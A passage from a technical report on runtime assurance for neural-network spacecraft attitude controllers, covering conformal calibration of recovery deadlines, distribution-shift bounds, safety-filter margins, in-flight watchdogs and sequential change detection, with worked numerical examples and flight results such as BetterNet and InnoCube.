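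Under the stronger request, the deadline for 199 runs is the 195th-shortest recovery time, so only four runs may fail to recover, compared with nine before. A controller that recovers 97.8% of the time would average about four failures and would often exceed that limit. With 999 runs, 38 may fail and the same controller would average 22, so it would nearly always get a finite deadline. A larger calibration set therefore helps a controller that recovers comfortably more often than the claim requires, but it cannot make up for a recovery rate below the requirement.

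A team can usually produce a thousand simulated runs easily. Runs on real hardware are expensive, and a team with 20 of them can make only a weak claim about coverage. Adding a few hardware runs to a large simulated set does not solve this, because the new run in flight resembles the hardware runs and may not resemble the simulated ones.

Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold during operation. Adaptive conformal inference does this by making the threshold more cautious after an error and relaxing it slightly after a success. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) combines it with a learned safety filter. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for systems whose data distribution is unknown and may change over time.

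These methods suit decisions that a system makes many times and can check soon afterwards. A recovery deadline offers few chances to learn. A spacecraft with three actuator faults in its lifetime would update its deadline three times. If the fallback took over during one of them, nobody would know whether the network would have recovered a few seconds later.

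## Working out what each guarantee is worth outside the envelope

When a spacecraft leaves the controller envelope, some of its guarantees lapse and others continue to hold, because they depend on different assumptions.

| Guarantee | What it assumes | What lapses if the assumption fails | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested performance: the learned controller succeeds | Conditions lie inside the controller envelope | The evidence that the controller will succeed | The filter's proof, if the filter assumptions still hold |
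| Filter invariance: the spacecraft stays in the safe set | Dynamics, disturbances, actuators, sensing and timing match the filter assumptions | The proof that the spacecraft will obey the rules | Any fallback that does not need the failed assumption, such as harmless drifting |
| Recovery-deadline coverage: 95% of runs recover in time | The new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs | The 95% figure | The clock and the hard limit, plus a lower coverage figure if the shift is small |
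| Watchdog error rate: 5% of healthy runs raise an alarm | Healthy flight data resemble the healthy data used to set the threshold | The 5% figure | The fallback, if it does not depend on the watchdog |

A filter's proof can still hold after the spacecraft leaves the controller's envelope. Breeden and Panagou's *Autonomous Spacecraft Attitude Reorientation Using Robust Sampled-Data Control Barrier Functions* proves that a turning spacecraft stays within its pointing and rate limits. The proof assumes limited control inputs, bounded disturbances, and commands that update at a fixed rate and stay constant between updates. A spin rate that was absent from the network's training violates none of these assumptions, but a wheel that has lost half its torque may violate the one about control inputs.

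The guarantees also fail in different ways. A proof for disturbances up to 0.002 rad/s² doesn't apply to anything larger, while a statistical guarantee weakens gradually as flight conditions move away from the calibration data.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) rely on more than one guarantee in their framework for vehicles with learned perception. They calibrate a runtime monitor with conformal prediction, and the controller always keeps a fallback plan available that does not use the perception system. If the monitor's calibrated error rate does not hold in a new environment, the fallback plan remains available, but something still has to trigger it.

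### How much coverage a shift can remove

Let P be the distribution of the calibration runs and Q the distribution of runs in flight. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of runs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no runs in common.

Once the team has fixed a deadline, the runs that meet it form one such set. The probability of meeting the deadline therefore cannot differ between P and Q by more than TV(P, Q). The conformal proof gives a probability of at least 1 − α under P, averaged over calibration sets, so

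coverage in flight ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q)

Coverage often falls by much less than the bound allows. Suppose half the calibration runs have a mild loss of wheel torque and half a severe one. A deadline of about 40 seconds covers 99% of the mild faults and 91% of the severe ones, which averages 95%. In flight, 20% of faults are mild and 80% are severe. The total variation distance is 0.3, so the bound guarantees only 65% coverage, but the actual coverage is 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 91% = 92.6%.

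With two kinds of fault, the loss of coverage equals the total variation distance times the difference in coverage between the two kinds, here 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 percentage points. A shift between faults that take equally long to fix does not reduce coverage. The team can therefore apply the bound to recovery times alone and ignore every other difference between calibration and flight.

Even so, a team can rarely measure the distance before launch. InnoCube's seven simulated settling times did not overlap with the seven from flight. If the full distributions did not overlap either, the distance would be 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing.

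### When some episodes fall outside

A more useful calculation is possible if the team can estimate how often the spacecraft will leave the envelope. Suppose the calibration runs represent the envelope accurately and the deadline covers 95% of episodes inside it. An episode here is one fault and the attempt to recover from it. If 10% of episodes fall outside, then

coverage = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × c

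where c is the share of outside episodes that meet the deadline. In the worst case c is zero and coverage is 85.5%. The general bound gives 85%, which is slightly lower because it ignores the fact that 5% of the displaced episodes would have missed the deadline anyway.

If 60% of the outside episodes meet the deadline, coverage is 91.5%. That 60% seems plausible, since the retrained controller in Shojaei's results scored 57–67% beyond its training range. Those scores would give coverage of 91.2–92.2% if every recovery met the deadline, and less if some were late.

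By the same formula, keeping overall coverage at 90% allows at most 5.3% of episodes to fall outside the envelope if none of those recover in time, or 14.3% if 60% do. A longer deadline can partly compensate for more exits. With 10% of episodes outside and 60% of those meeting the deadline, reaching 95% overall would require 98.9% coverage inside the envelope. If none of that 10% recover, overall coverage cannot exceed 90%, however long the deadline is.

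An average also may not show how the exits are distributed across missions. A permanently damaged wheel may put every later episode outside the envelope, so "10% of episodes" could mean that one mission in ten is outside it throughout. Over ten episodes, a typical mission would miss the deadline 0.5 times on average, while the damaged one would miss it four times. The operators of the damaged spacecraft need the 60% figure, because the 91.5% average no longer applies to their mission.

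### From missed deadlines to total risk

A missed deadline is not an accident, since the fallback then takes over. To find the risk of harm, such as a camera pointing at the Sun, the team can split it by whether the spacecraft leaves the envelope:

total risk ≤ r_in + q × r_out

Here r_in is the probability of harm in an episode that stays inside the envelope, q is the probability of an exit, and r_out is the probability of harm after an exit. The auditing section explains how to estimate q.

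Both r_in and r_out depend on whether the filter assumptions hold, so it helps to divide the episodes again. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Conditions | Episodes per million | Chance of harm | Harmful episodes per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the envelope, filter assumptions hold | 985,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| Inside the envelope, filter assumptions fail | 5,000 | 1% | 50 |
| Outside the envelope, filter assumptions hold | 8,000 | 0.1% | 8 |
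| Outside the envelope, filter assumptions fail | 2,000 | 30% | 600 |

The total is 668 harmful episodes per million, and 90% of them come from the 2,000 episodes (0.2%) in which both protections fail. Making the spacecraft ten times safer inside the envelope would only reduce the total to about 614. If the team instead redesigned the filter for weaker actuators, so that its assumptions held in half of those 2,000 episodes, the total would fall to about 369.

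In this example q is 1% and r_out is about 6%, but r_out is the hardest number to support with evidence. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* discusses the same difficulty for controllers that adapt to aircraft damage. Within the stated damage assumptions, approving the controller is conceptually a standard certification problem. Outside them, the only evidence comes from simulations, which give weak assurance. Rushby adds that useful damage assumptions are almost impossible to state. For example, part of a flight surface might come off cleanly, or it might stay attached and flap.

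A team with no evidence about r_out should set it to 1. The bound on total risk then rises to about 1%, which is 15 times the figure in the example. If the mission allows one harmful episode in 1,000, the team has to show that q is below about 0.094%, provide evidence for a lower r_out, or reduce r_in.

### Reweighting the calibration runs

If a team knows how flight conditions will differ from the calibration data, it can correct for the difference with weights. Each calibration run gets the weight

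w = (probability of its condition in flight) ÷ (probability in calibration)

In the earlier example, severe faults make up 80% of flight faults but only 50% of the calibration runs, so each severe run has a weight of 1.6 and each mild run has a weight of 0.4. The new deadline is the shortest time by which runs with 95% of the total weight have recovered. The total includes the weight of the new run, which the method treats as never recovering. If 60 seconds covers every mild fault and 95% of severe ones, it covers 96% of faults in flight. Weighting therefore lengthens the deadline from about 40 seconds to about 60.

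Uneven weights make the data less informative, because the result depends more on the heavily weighted runs. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 147, so the 200 weighted runs provide about as much information as 147 equally weighted ones.

The weights also have to be accurate. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* that teams have to estimate these probability ratios in practice, which can reduce coverage. A spacecraft team has few flight faults to estimate them from.

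Weighting corrects for how often each condition occurs, but not for how the spacecraft behaves in it. Every simulated InnoCube turn settled faster than every real one, so no choice of weights could have produced a finite deadline long enough for even the fastest real turn.

Conditions missing from the calibration runs cause a similar problem. If reversed wheels account for 5% of flight faults but appear in none of the calibration runs, those runs contain no information about how long a reversed wheel takes to handle. When one occurs in flight, the formula divides by zero, so the new run has infinite weight and the correct deadline is infinite. Software that caps the weights would return a finite deadline, but with no guarantee for that fault.

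### Calibrating each fault class separately

An overall coverage figure can hide complete failure in a rare class. *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity* (Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from monitors that predict how close a system will come to breaking a rule. Suppose 95% of runs obey the rule and 5% break it. A monitor whose prediction interval contains the true value in all the runs that obey the rule, but in none that break it, still has 95% coverage.

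Group-wise calibration prevents this by setting each class's threshold from that class's own runs. The guarantee then holds within each class, provided new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs of the same class. For example, a team could set separate recovery deadlines for weak wheels, reversed wheels and leaking thrusters.

To choose among these deadlines, the spacecraft has to identify its fault. If it mistakes a reversed wheel for a weak one, it may apply a deadline that is too short. Cairoli and colleagues face the same difficulty, because a monitor cannot determine beforehand whether a run will break the rule. They calculate one interval for each outcome and combine the two. The equivalent for a spacecraft is to use the longest deadline of any class, which gives every class at least 95% coverage but delays the fallback longer than necessary for some faults. The guarantee covers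 only the fault classes the team has listed.

Each class also needs enough runs. If a team divides 199 runs equally among eight classes, each has about 25, and the 95% rule selects the longest of the 25 times, so a single run that never recovers makes the deadline for its class infinite. The team then has to add runs for every class, in practice by simulation.

A team might also want 95% coverage for every individual starting state. Cairoli and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee this from a finite sample without assumptions about the distribution. They approximate it by weighting each calibration run by how close its starting state is to the current one, from almost 1 for a nearby run to almost 0 for a distant one. With α = 0.05, the weights must add up to at least 19 for the threshold to be finite, which is equivalent to 19 runs that started in exactly the current state.

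This method therefore gives no finite answer when the spacecraft is far from all the calibration data, which is reasonable outside the envelope. But the distance includes only the quantities the team chose, so the method, like the Gaussian-process shield, can miss a weakened wheel at a familiar spin rate.

### Allowing for a shift of known size

Robust methods add protection against any shift up to a stated size. The simplest version adds the size of the shift to the coverage target. If the total variation distance is at most 0.03, a team that wants 95% coverage in flight can calibrate for 98%. With 199 runs, the deadline is then the 196th shortest recovery time instead of the 190th, so at most three runs can fail to recover if the deadline is to be finite. If the distance could be 0.05 or more, the team would have to calibrate for 100%, and no finite deadline would be long enough.

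Another version limits how much each result can change instead of how much probability can move. If recovery in flight takes at most 20 seconds longer than it would in simulation, adding 20 seconds to the deadline preserves the coverage, even if every run is slower.

The guarantee holds only if the stated limit is large enough. For InnoCube, an engineer who knew that a wheel could be unresponsive for 20 seconds might have allowed 20 extra seconds. But the slowest real turn took at least 58 seconds longer than any simulated one, a difference the team could calculate only after the flight. Other robust methods measure the shift with different formulas, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that the control methods using them require the permitted set of distributions to be known exactly.

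### Adjusting the threshold in operation

Adaptive methods do not require a limit on the shift, because they correct the threshold after each result. In the standard form that Wu and colleagues describe, a working error level a changes after each prediction:

new a = a + γ(α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the result fell outside the predicted bound and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. Lowering a widens the bound. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, each miss lowers a by 0.019 and each success raises it by 0.001, so one miss cancels 19 successes.

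This balance keeps the long-run error rate near 5%. If a falls below zero, the bound becomes as wide as possible and a miss cannot occur. If a rises above one, the bound is empty and a miss is certain. The level a can therefore never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it starts at 0.05, then after T predictions the share of misses can differ from 5% by at most

(0.95 + 0.02) ÷ (0.02 × T) = 48.5 ÷ T

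Bringing this difference below one percentage point takes 4,850 predictions. A filter that predicts the spacecraft's distance to the Sun limit once a second makes that many in about 81 minutes, which is most of one low orbit.

However, the rule allows several misses in a row. Starting from 0.05, the level falls to 0.031, then 0.012, then −0.007, so the method can be wrong for three consecutive seconds before the bound reaches its maximum. A satellite turning at 2°/s covers 6° in that time, more than six times its stopping angle in the earlier Sun example.

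Wu and colleagues criticise the standard method for reacting the same way to a near miss as to a catastrophic failure. When a miss coincides with a broken constraint, their version multiplies it by 1 + β × cost, where cost measures the violation's severity. With β = 10 and a cost of 0.5, one such miss counts as six and lowers a by 0.119, enough to widen the bound to its maximum immediately. In their experiments, this reduced the average frequency and cost of violations compared with the standard method. The guarantees still concern long-run averages, though, and the correction comes only after the first severe violation.

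### When the controller causes the shift

Flight conditions can differ from the calibration data even if the spacecraft and its environment have not changed. A new filter or retrained network sends different commands, so the spacecraft visits different states, where the filter's model may be less accurate.

This matters particularly when a team uses data to decide how much model error a barrier filter should allow for. The team runs the vehicle, records the largest model error in each run, and chooses a margin r that covers, for example, 90% of runs. The filter then requires the barrier inequality to hold with that margin to spare. Adding the margin changes the filter's commands, and therefore the errors the margin is meant to cover.

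Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a simple example of how badly this can fail. Let x be the distance to a boundary that the vehicle must not cross. The filter's model predicts that a command u changes x at the rate u, but the real rate is −(1 + x)u, so the vehicle moves in the opposite direction.

During calibration, the controller always commands −0.3. This moves the vehicle away from the boundary, so every run is safe. With starting distances between 0 and 1 and runs lasting two time units, a margin of 1.34 covers 90% of the model errors. The filter then requires

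u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34

At every starting distance this forces u to be at least 0.84, which drives the vehicle towards the boundary. Every run crosses it within about 1.2 time units. The model error is now at least 2.5 in every run, so the margin never covers it. The ranges of the old and new errors do not overlap, so the total variation distance between their distributions is 1, and coverage falls from 90% to zero. This is the same problem as with the reversed actuator, except that here the calibration data came only from safe runs and did not reveal it.

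The same paper reports a milder case than a model with the wrong sign, in simulations of a quadcopter where a barrier filter keeps a learned controller away from obstacles. A larger margin makes the quadcopter stop more often, and the sudden changes in speed introduce damping that the filter's model leaves out. A more cautious filter therefore produces larger model errors.

To deal with this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the margin in rounds, with an allowance for how much each update could change the errors:

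1. Run the vehicle with the current margin, r_old, and record the largest model error in each run.
2. Find a value q that covers the required share of these errors, with some allowance for sampling error.
3. Calculate κ, the most that a run's largest error can change for each unit of change in the margin.
4. Choose the smallest new margin r that satisfies r ≥ q + κ|r − r_old|.
5. Repeat with the new margin.

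For example, if the current margin is 2.0, q is 1.35 and κ is 0.3, the new margin is 1.5. Reducing the margin by 0.5 could increase the errors by up to 0.15, and 1.35 + 0.15 = 1.5. If the current margin were 1.0, the new one would also be 1.5, because the margin would again change by 0.5.

If κ is below one, this calculation always has a solution. If κ is one or more and the current margin is too small, increasing the margin may increase the errors at least as fast, in which case no margin satisfies the rule. In the wrong-sign example, the error grows by at least two units for each unit of margin while the filter is active, so the method would correctly find no valid margin for that model.

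The paper proves that each new margin has the required coverage with a stated confidence, and that the margins settle close to a stable value if κ is below one third. It tests the method in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles and a coverage target of 90%. Each of 20 rounds uses 200 runs for calibration and another 500 for evaluation.

| How the team sets the margin | Final margin | Runs whose model error stayed within the margin | Runs without a collision |
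|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrates once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrates each round, with no allowance for the update | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrates each round, with the allowance | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

With no margin, 73.8% of runs ended in a collision, so the filter needed some allowance for model error. All three calibrated margins prevented every collision, including the two that missed the coverage target. The statistical guarantee can therefore fail without a collision. Keeping the error within the margin is sufficient for safety but not always necessary, since a large error far from an obstacle may do no harm. Coverage can also be sensitive to the size of the margin, as a 6% increase in the margin raised coverage from 66.8% to 99.8%.

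Part of the excess over 90% comes from the allowance for sampling error. With 200 runs and the settings used in the maze, the method takes the 198th smallest error, whereas a simple 90% rule would take about the 180th. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, the same formula needs at least 600 runs per round, about ten times the minimum of 59 given by the exact calculation for recovery deadlines.

A reviewer should also ask where κ came from. The paper lists it as an experiment setting, with values of 0.3 for the maze, 0.6 for the quadcopter and 0.8 for an inverted pendulum. Only the maze value satisfies the condition for the margins to settle. The paper also gives a way to derive κ from limits on how sharply the dynamics and the filter's commands vary, but the resulting estimate grows exponentially with the length of the run. If the true sensitivity is higher than the κ used in the calculation,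 the coverage guarantee does not hold.

This approach covers only shifts that come from changing the filter. Every round has to draw its starting states from the same distribution, and the true dynamics have to stay the same. The margin does not account for a wheel that fails after the last round. Because each round needs hundreds of runs, a spacecraft team would also have to do the work in simulation, which would not reveal the simulator's own errors.

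If a spacecraft has several calibrated protections, the team should finalize the network first and then the filter. The filter affects how the spacecraft recovers from a fault, so the team should calibrate the recovery deadline and the watchdog afterward, on fresh runs with the final network and filter in place. If it later widens the filter's margin, it has to repeat both calibrations, even though the network's weights have not changed.

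## Detecting in flight that the envelope has been left

No sensor directly measures whether a spacecraft is still inside its controller's operating envelope, so a watchdog has to infer an exit from the four kinds of evidence available, each of which has gaps.

| Evidence | Example of an alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range checks on measured variables | The spin rate exceeds 4°/s | Conditions that no sensor measures, and errors in the sensors |
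| Estimates of hidden parameters | A wheel seems to deliver 60% of the commanded torque | Faults that do not affect the current motion, and faults that the model has no parameter for |
| Novelty scores on inputs or network activations | The network's internal values differ from those in test runs | Changes that leave these values looking normal, and whether a change matters |
| Predictions of failure | The chance of meeting the pointing limit drops to 40% | Failures unlike any in the predictor's data |

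### Range checks and hidden parameters

A range check needs almost no computation and can react to a single reading. It should include the joint restrictions as well as the separate ranges. In the illustrative envelope for the AFRL pointing task, a spin of 3°/s and a wheel speed of 1,090 rpm are each acceptable, but together they require 1,090 + 138 × 3 = 1,504 rpm, just over the wheel's limit of 1,500.

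A range check can miss an exit from the envelope when sensor readings are wrong. A gyroscope with an uncorrected offset as large as InnoCube's 0.761°/s could read 3.4°/s while the satellite was spinning at about 4.2°/s, outside the claimed range.

Estimating a hidden parameter means comparing the spacecraft's motion with what the commands should have produced. Suppose the network commands an acceleration of 0.5°/s² for one second. A healthy wheel changes the spin by 0.5°/s, and a wheel at half strength changes it by 0.25°/s. If each gyroscope reading has noise of about 0.011°/s, the difference between two readings has noise of about 0.016°/s, so the 0.25°/s shortfall is obvious after one second.

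While the satellite holds still, the commands might be only 0.01°/s². The turn rates produced by a healthy wheel and a weak one then differ by 0.005°/s, about a third of the noise, and the estimator would need nearly 90 such commands before the difference reached three times the noise. So a wheel can fail during a quiet observation and go unnoticed until the next large turn, when the satellite needs that wheel.

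*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier flight-test method that repeatedly estimates how an aircraft responds to its controls and aborts the manoeuvre if the estimates leave set bounds. The same approach would suit a spacecraft whose envelope specifies ranges for wheel torque and inertia.

### Novelty scores and predictions of failure

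A novelty score measures how far current data differ from data the team has already seen. It can use the network's inputs or its activations, the intermediate values the network computes to produce a command.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that records which neurons in a layer are active and which are at zero. Its "comfort zone" contains every pattern that occurred for correctly classified training images, plus patterns that differ from these in only a few neurons. A controller does not classify anything, so a spacecraft team would have to collect patterns from simulated runs that met the requirements. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a monitor that stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and warns if any neuron leaves its bounds. Like separate ranges in an envelope, separate bounds can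 miss new combinations of values. If two neurons always rose together in the recorded data, the monitor would still accept a high value for one and a low value for the other.

Both methods depend on the fault changing what the network receives. When a wheel first weakens, the pointing error and spin rate can look normal. A network that also receives its recent commands is more likely to register the mismatch between those commands and the spacecraft's response.

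A failure predictor estimates whether the spacecraft is about to break a requirement. Feldman and colleagues built one for a simulated aircraft manoeuvre with uncertain aircraft parameters. A run counted as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. A linear model used the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, and the monitor checked whether that state was closer to examples from unsafe runs or from safe ones. With only 50 unsafe runs for calibration, the share of failures without a timely alarm stayed below the chosen limit.

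The predictor learned to recognize danger from those 50 runs. If a real aircraft failed in a way the runs did not include, its readings might resemble the safe examples. In this experiment, applying the known 0.5 g limit directly to the predicted state separated safe from unsafe runs even better than the learned comparison did. If engineers can state a limit as an explicit rule, they should probably use that rule and keep the learned comparison for requirements that are hard to calculate on board.

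### Unfamiliar conditions are not always unsafe

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) compared novelty with safety in a standard control problem, a cart that balances a pole. The pole had to stay within 12° of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The team trained a small network, then changed the gravity, pole length and pole mass and simulated 100 runs at each setting.

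For many settings, the motion became far less likely under the training distribution but stayed far from the safety limits. A novelty alarm would have gone off in many runs that needed no intervention. On average, the controller performed well when pole mass changed, but it tended to do worse with stronger gravity and a certain range of pole lengths.

InnoCube provides a single example from orbit, the turn that succeeded although it began at 6.16°/s, outside the range of starting spins used in training. Shojaei's simulations suggest such cases could be common, since the retrained controller recovered from 57–67% of faults beyond its training range. A perfect exit detector that always switched to the fallback would therefore have interrupted a successful recovery more often than not.

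A controller can also fail inside its envelope. Suppose 10% of episodes fall outside the envelope and 40% of those fail, while 5% of the episodes inside fail. Failures outside then make up 4% of all episodes and failures inside 4.5%, so a perfect exit detector would miss more than half of all failures.

Lin and colleagues predict the distance to the safety limits instead of measuring novelty. They widen the uncertainty around each prediction with adaptive conformal inference, so their guarantee holds on average over the long run, but not at any particular moment. They also assume that the monitor receives the system's exact state, which would not be true if a gyroscope had an undetected offset.

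Novelty still matters when a watchdog predicts failure, because it indicates whether the prediction has relevant data behind it. A watchdog can report both.

### The BetterNet watchdog in orbit

Hobbs and colleagues fitted BetterNet, the watchdog on AFRL's CubeSat, on the ground with data from Basilisk, their medium-fidelity simulator. This statistical model relates the controller's activations to the probability of keeping the sensor within 30° of its target and at least 45° from the Sun. A separate outlier score rises when the activations fall outside the data used to fit BetterNet.

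The controller was trained on separate data from a simpler model, and the Basilisk runs do not define its envelope. A low outlier score means that the flight resembles those runs, which supports BetterNet's prediction but does not establish that every condition is inside the claimed range.

In flight, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds. The satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds but continued to avoid the Sun. The outlier score stayed low throughout, so the watchdog would have given no warning of the lapse if it had relied on novelty alone.

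The result is encouraging because a model fitted entirely on simulation made a correct prediction from real flight data, but it is only one event. If a detector catches the only failure that occurs, the 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 5%, because a detector with that rate would still catch a single failure one time in twenty. One flight also provides little evidence about false alarms.

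Hobbs and colleagues describe when the prediction visibly began to fall, but give no threshold at which BetterNet would have raised an alarm, so the 350 seconds between the two times can't yet be taken as a warning time. With a threshold low enough to avoid false alarms, the alarm might have come much later.

A simpler alarm based on the Sun's angle relative to the target might have given a similar warning without monitoring the network's activations. The satellite can calculate this angle from its orbit, and the angle can change by 3.8° per minute, or about 22° in 350 seconds. The published results do not compare the two methods, so it is unclear how much the activations added.

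The flight did not test whether the outlier score can detect an exit from the envelope. The score stayed low in conditions that resembled the simulations, as it should, but a score that never rises would have done the same. Testing detection would require flights or hardware runs in conditions deliberately set outside the fitting data, such as a weakened wheel.

AFRL says the watchdog is meant to detect when an AI system approaches unverified situations so that a backup can take over. BetterNet and the guardrails ran in shadow mode, so no backup took over in this test. Shadow mode makes alarms easier to evaluate, because the controller keeps running and the team can see whether it fails. When an active watchdog intervenes, the team loses that evidence. But the team cannot learn from shadow mode whether the switch would have worked or whether the fallback would have done better. If the Sun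 was within 15° of the target, no controller could have met both requirements, so switching to the fallback would not have helped.

Hobbs and colleagues left the full description and analysis of the guardrails' performance to future work, which does not seem to have appeared by early October 2026. The Hivemind flight used the opposite arrangement, in which safety software had to approve commands, but SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) gives no missed-alarm or false-alarm rates for that software.

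### Setting the alarm threshold

A team can calibrate a watchdog on healthy runs or on faulty ones, and the choice determines which type of error the team can limit. Setting the alarm threshold so that 95% of healthy runs stay below it limits false alarms to about 5% of healthy runs, but the team needs examples of faults to limit how many the watchdog misses.

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone calibrated their monitor on faults. They simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway, with a network that estimated its position and heading from camera images. The network was trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, but in the tests rain or snow could set in partway through a run. They defined a fault as an error of more than 7° in the estimated heading or more than 1.3 m in the estimated sideways position.

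For the novelty score, the team used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. The rebuilding error tends to be larger for unfamiliar images. Calibration then took three steps:

1. Simulate runs with the true position available, and find the first moment at which each run has a fault.
2. Record the novelty score at that moment, and discard runs without a fault.
3. Set the threshold so that only a small, chosen share of the recorded scores lie below it.

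With 99 recorded faults, for example, the team could set the threshold at the fourth-lowest score. A new fault that is exchangeable with the recorded ones would then have a 4% chance of scoring below the threshold, by the same ranking argument as for the recovery deadline.

The paper's general bound is

chance of a missed fault ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

where δ is the chosen share, n is the number of recorded faults and TV is the total variation distance between fault data in calibration and in flight. The middle term allows for rounding. With δ = 0.04 and n = 99, the bound is 5% if the distributions match and 15% if they differ by 0.1. An overall limit of 5% needs at least 20 faults in the calibration data, because with fewer the monitor has to raise an alarm all the time.

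The bound holds however many times the monitor checks the score, because an alarm counts as timely if it comes at or before the first fault. More frequent checks increase false alarms, which the bound does not cover. If the score had an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold in each second of healthy operation, a healthy ten-minute run would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm.

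Sinha and colleagues calibrated on 100 runs and tested on another 900. The rate of missed faults stayed within the bound at every setting they tried. With the overall limit at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. Without the fallback, it would have left in over 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped.

Their guarantee also requires a fallback that will work at the moment of the alarm. The taxiing aircraft could brake, but a delivery drone that loses its vision over a busy road has no safe place to land right below it. In a simulation of this case, Sinha and colleagues had the drone plan two trajectories at every step, one for its task and one that reached a safe landing area without the camera. Both plans started with the same command, so the escape plan was still available if the vision failed at the next step. The drone slowed down before the road until it had a plan for landing on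 the far side. When it instead looked for an escape only after the failure, it came down on the road.

For a satellite, the equivalent rule would allow a turn past the Sun only if the satellite could stop safely at every point in the turn without its star tracker. The watchdog could then miss at most a stated share of star-tracker faults, and the fallback could handle the faults the watchdog caught.

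### Detecting a change that builds up

A threshold on individual readings can miss a small change that persists, such as slowly increasing friction in a wheel. A sequential test accumulates evidence over many readings. The usual method uses conformal p-values and works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed.

For each new novelty score, the test calculates p, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high. If the scores are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, apart from rounding. The test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each reading. One multiplier from *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), with its adjustable setting at 0.9, is

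(1 − 0.9p) ÷ 0.55

A high score with p = 0.05 multiplies the stake by 1.74, and a low one with p = 0.95 multiplies it by 0.26. The multiplier averages 1 over all values of p, so the stake stays the same on average if nothing has changed.

The false-alarm bound follows from Ville's inequality. Suppose the test stops when the stake first reaches 100. Its expected value at that point is still at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 100 can be at most 1%. In general,

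P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

*Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that a test that raises its alarm when its statistic reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs. A fixed threshold applied to each reading separately does not give this guarantee.

If every reading after a change has p = 0.05, a fresh test reaches the threshold of 100 after nine readings. Raising the threshold to 10,000 cuts the false-alarm bound to 0.01% but lengthens the delay to 17 readings.

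The delay is longer if the change comes late. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) points out that its tests lose capital when nothing has changed. With the multiplier above, 100 healthy readings typically reduce that capital to less than a millionth of its starting value, and the test then needs about 35 readings after the change, instead of nine, to raise an alarm. After 1,000 healthy readings, it needs about 270.

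Restarting the test every 100 readings would keep it responsive, but each restart would raise the chance of a false alarm by as much as another percentage point. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software that instead combines bets started at different times, which keeps the overall bound on that chance. The paper also warns that the bound applies only if the sequence of p-values meets the test's validity condition.

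Spacecraft readings usually fail the exchangeability condition even when nothing is wrong. During a turn, the pointing error starts large and shrinks, so the order of the readings matters. Readings a second apart are also much more alike than readings from different turns. A control loop therefore does not produce the independent observations that *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) typically assumes.

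A team can come closer to meeting the condition by calculating one score per complete turn and comparing turns of the same type. Nine readings then require nine turns, which is fast enough to detect gradual wear but too slow for a failed wheel.

A controller that adapts in flight causes another difficulty because its learning changes the scores. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how far the exchangeability premise can be relied on when the system under test produces the scores that test it. An adapting controller might set off the alarm by improving, or make a real fault look normal by adjusting to it. The team should at least run the test on simulated healthy missions with adaptation switched on and count the false alarms.

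### The time budget

An alarm is only useful if enough time remains to act on it. For an adapting controller with a recovery deadline, the condition is

detection time + recovery deadline + switching time ≤ time until the hard limit

The time the fallback needs to stop the spacecraft does not appear in the sum, because the hard limit already leaves room for it.

Suppose a satellite's camera is 40° from the forbidden zone around the Sun and moving towards it at 0.5°/s. The hard limit at this speed is 1° from the zone, so the satellite has 39° to cover, which takes 78 seconds. The watchdog needs nine seconds and the recovery deadline is 60 seconds.

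| | Fallback uses running wheels | Fallback starts a spare wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9 s | 9 s |
| Recovery deadline | 60 s | 60 s |
| Switching | 1 s | 20 s |
| Total | 70 s | 89 s |
| Time until the hard limit | 78 s | 78 s |

The second column uses the 20 seconds for which InnoCube's wheels could stay unresponsive after the satellite switched them on. To fit the budget, the team would have to cut the recovery deadline to 49 seconds or keep the spare wheel running. It would also have to set the fallback's takeover boundary 11° from the zone instead of 1°, because the satellite turns another 10° in 20 seconds.

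The 78 seconds also depend on a speed limit. If the network could accelerate the satellite freely towards the Sun with the wheel strength used in the filter examples, the satellite would reach the point of no return in under four seconds, even without measurement errors or delays. Only the safety filter could react in time. If the filter limits the speed to 0.5°/s while the network tries to recover, 78 seconds is a reliable minimum.

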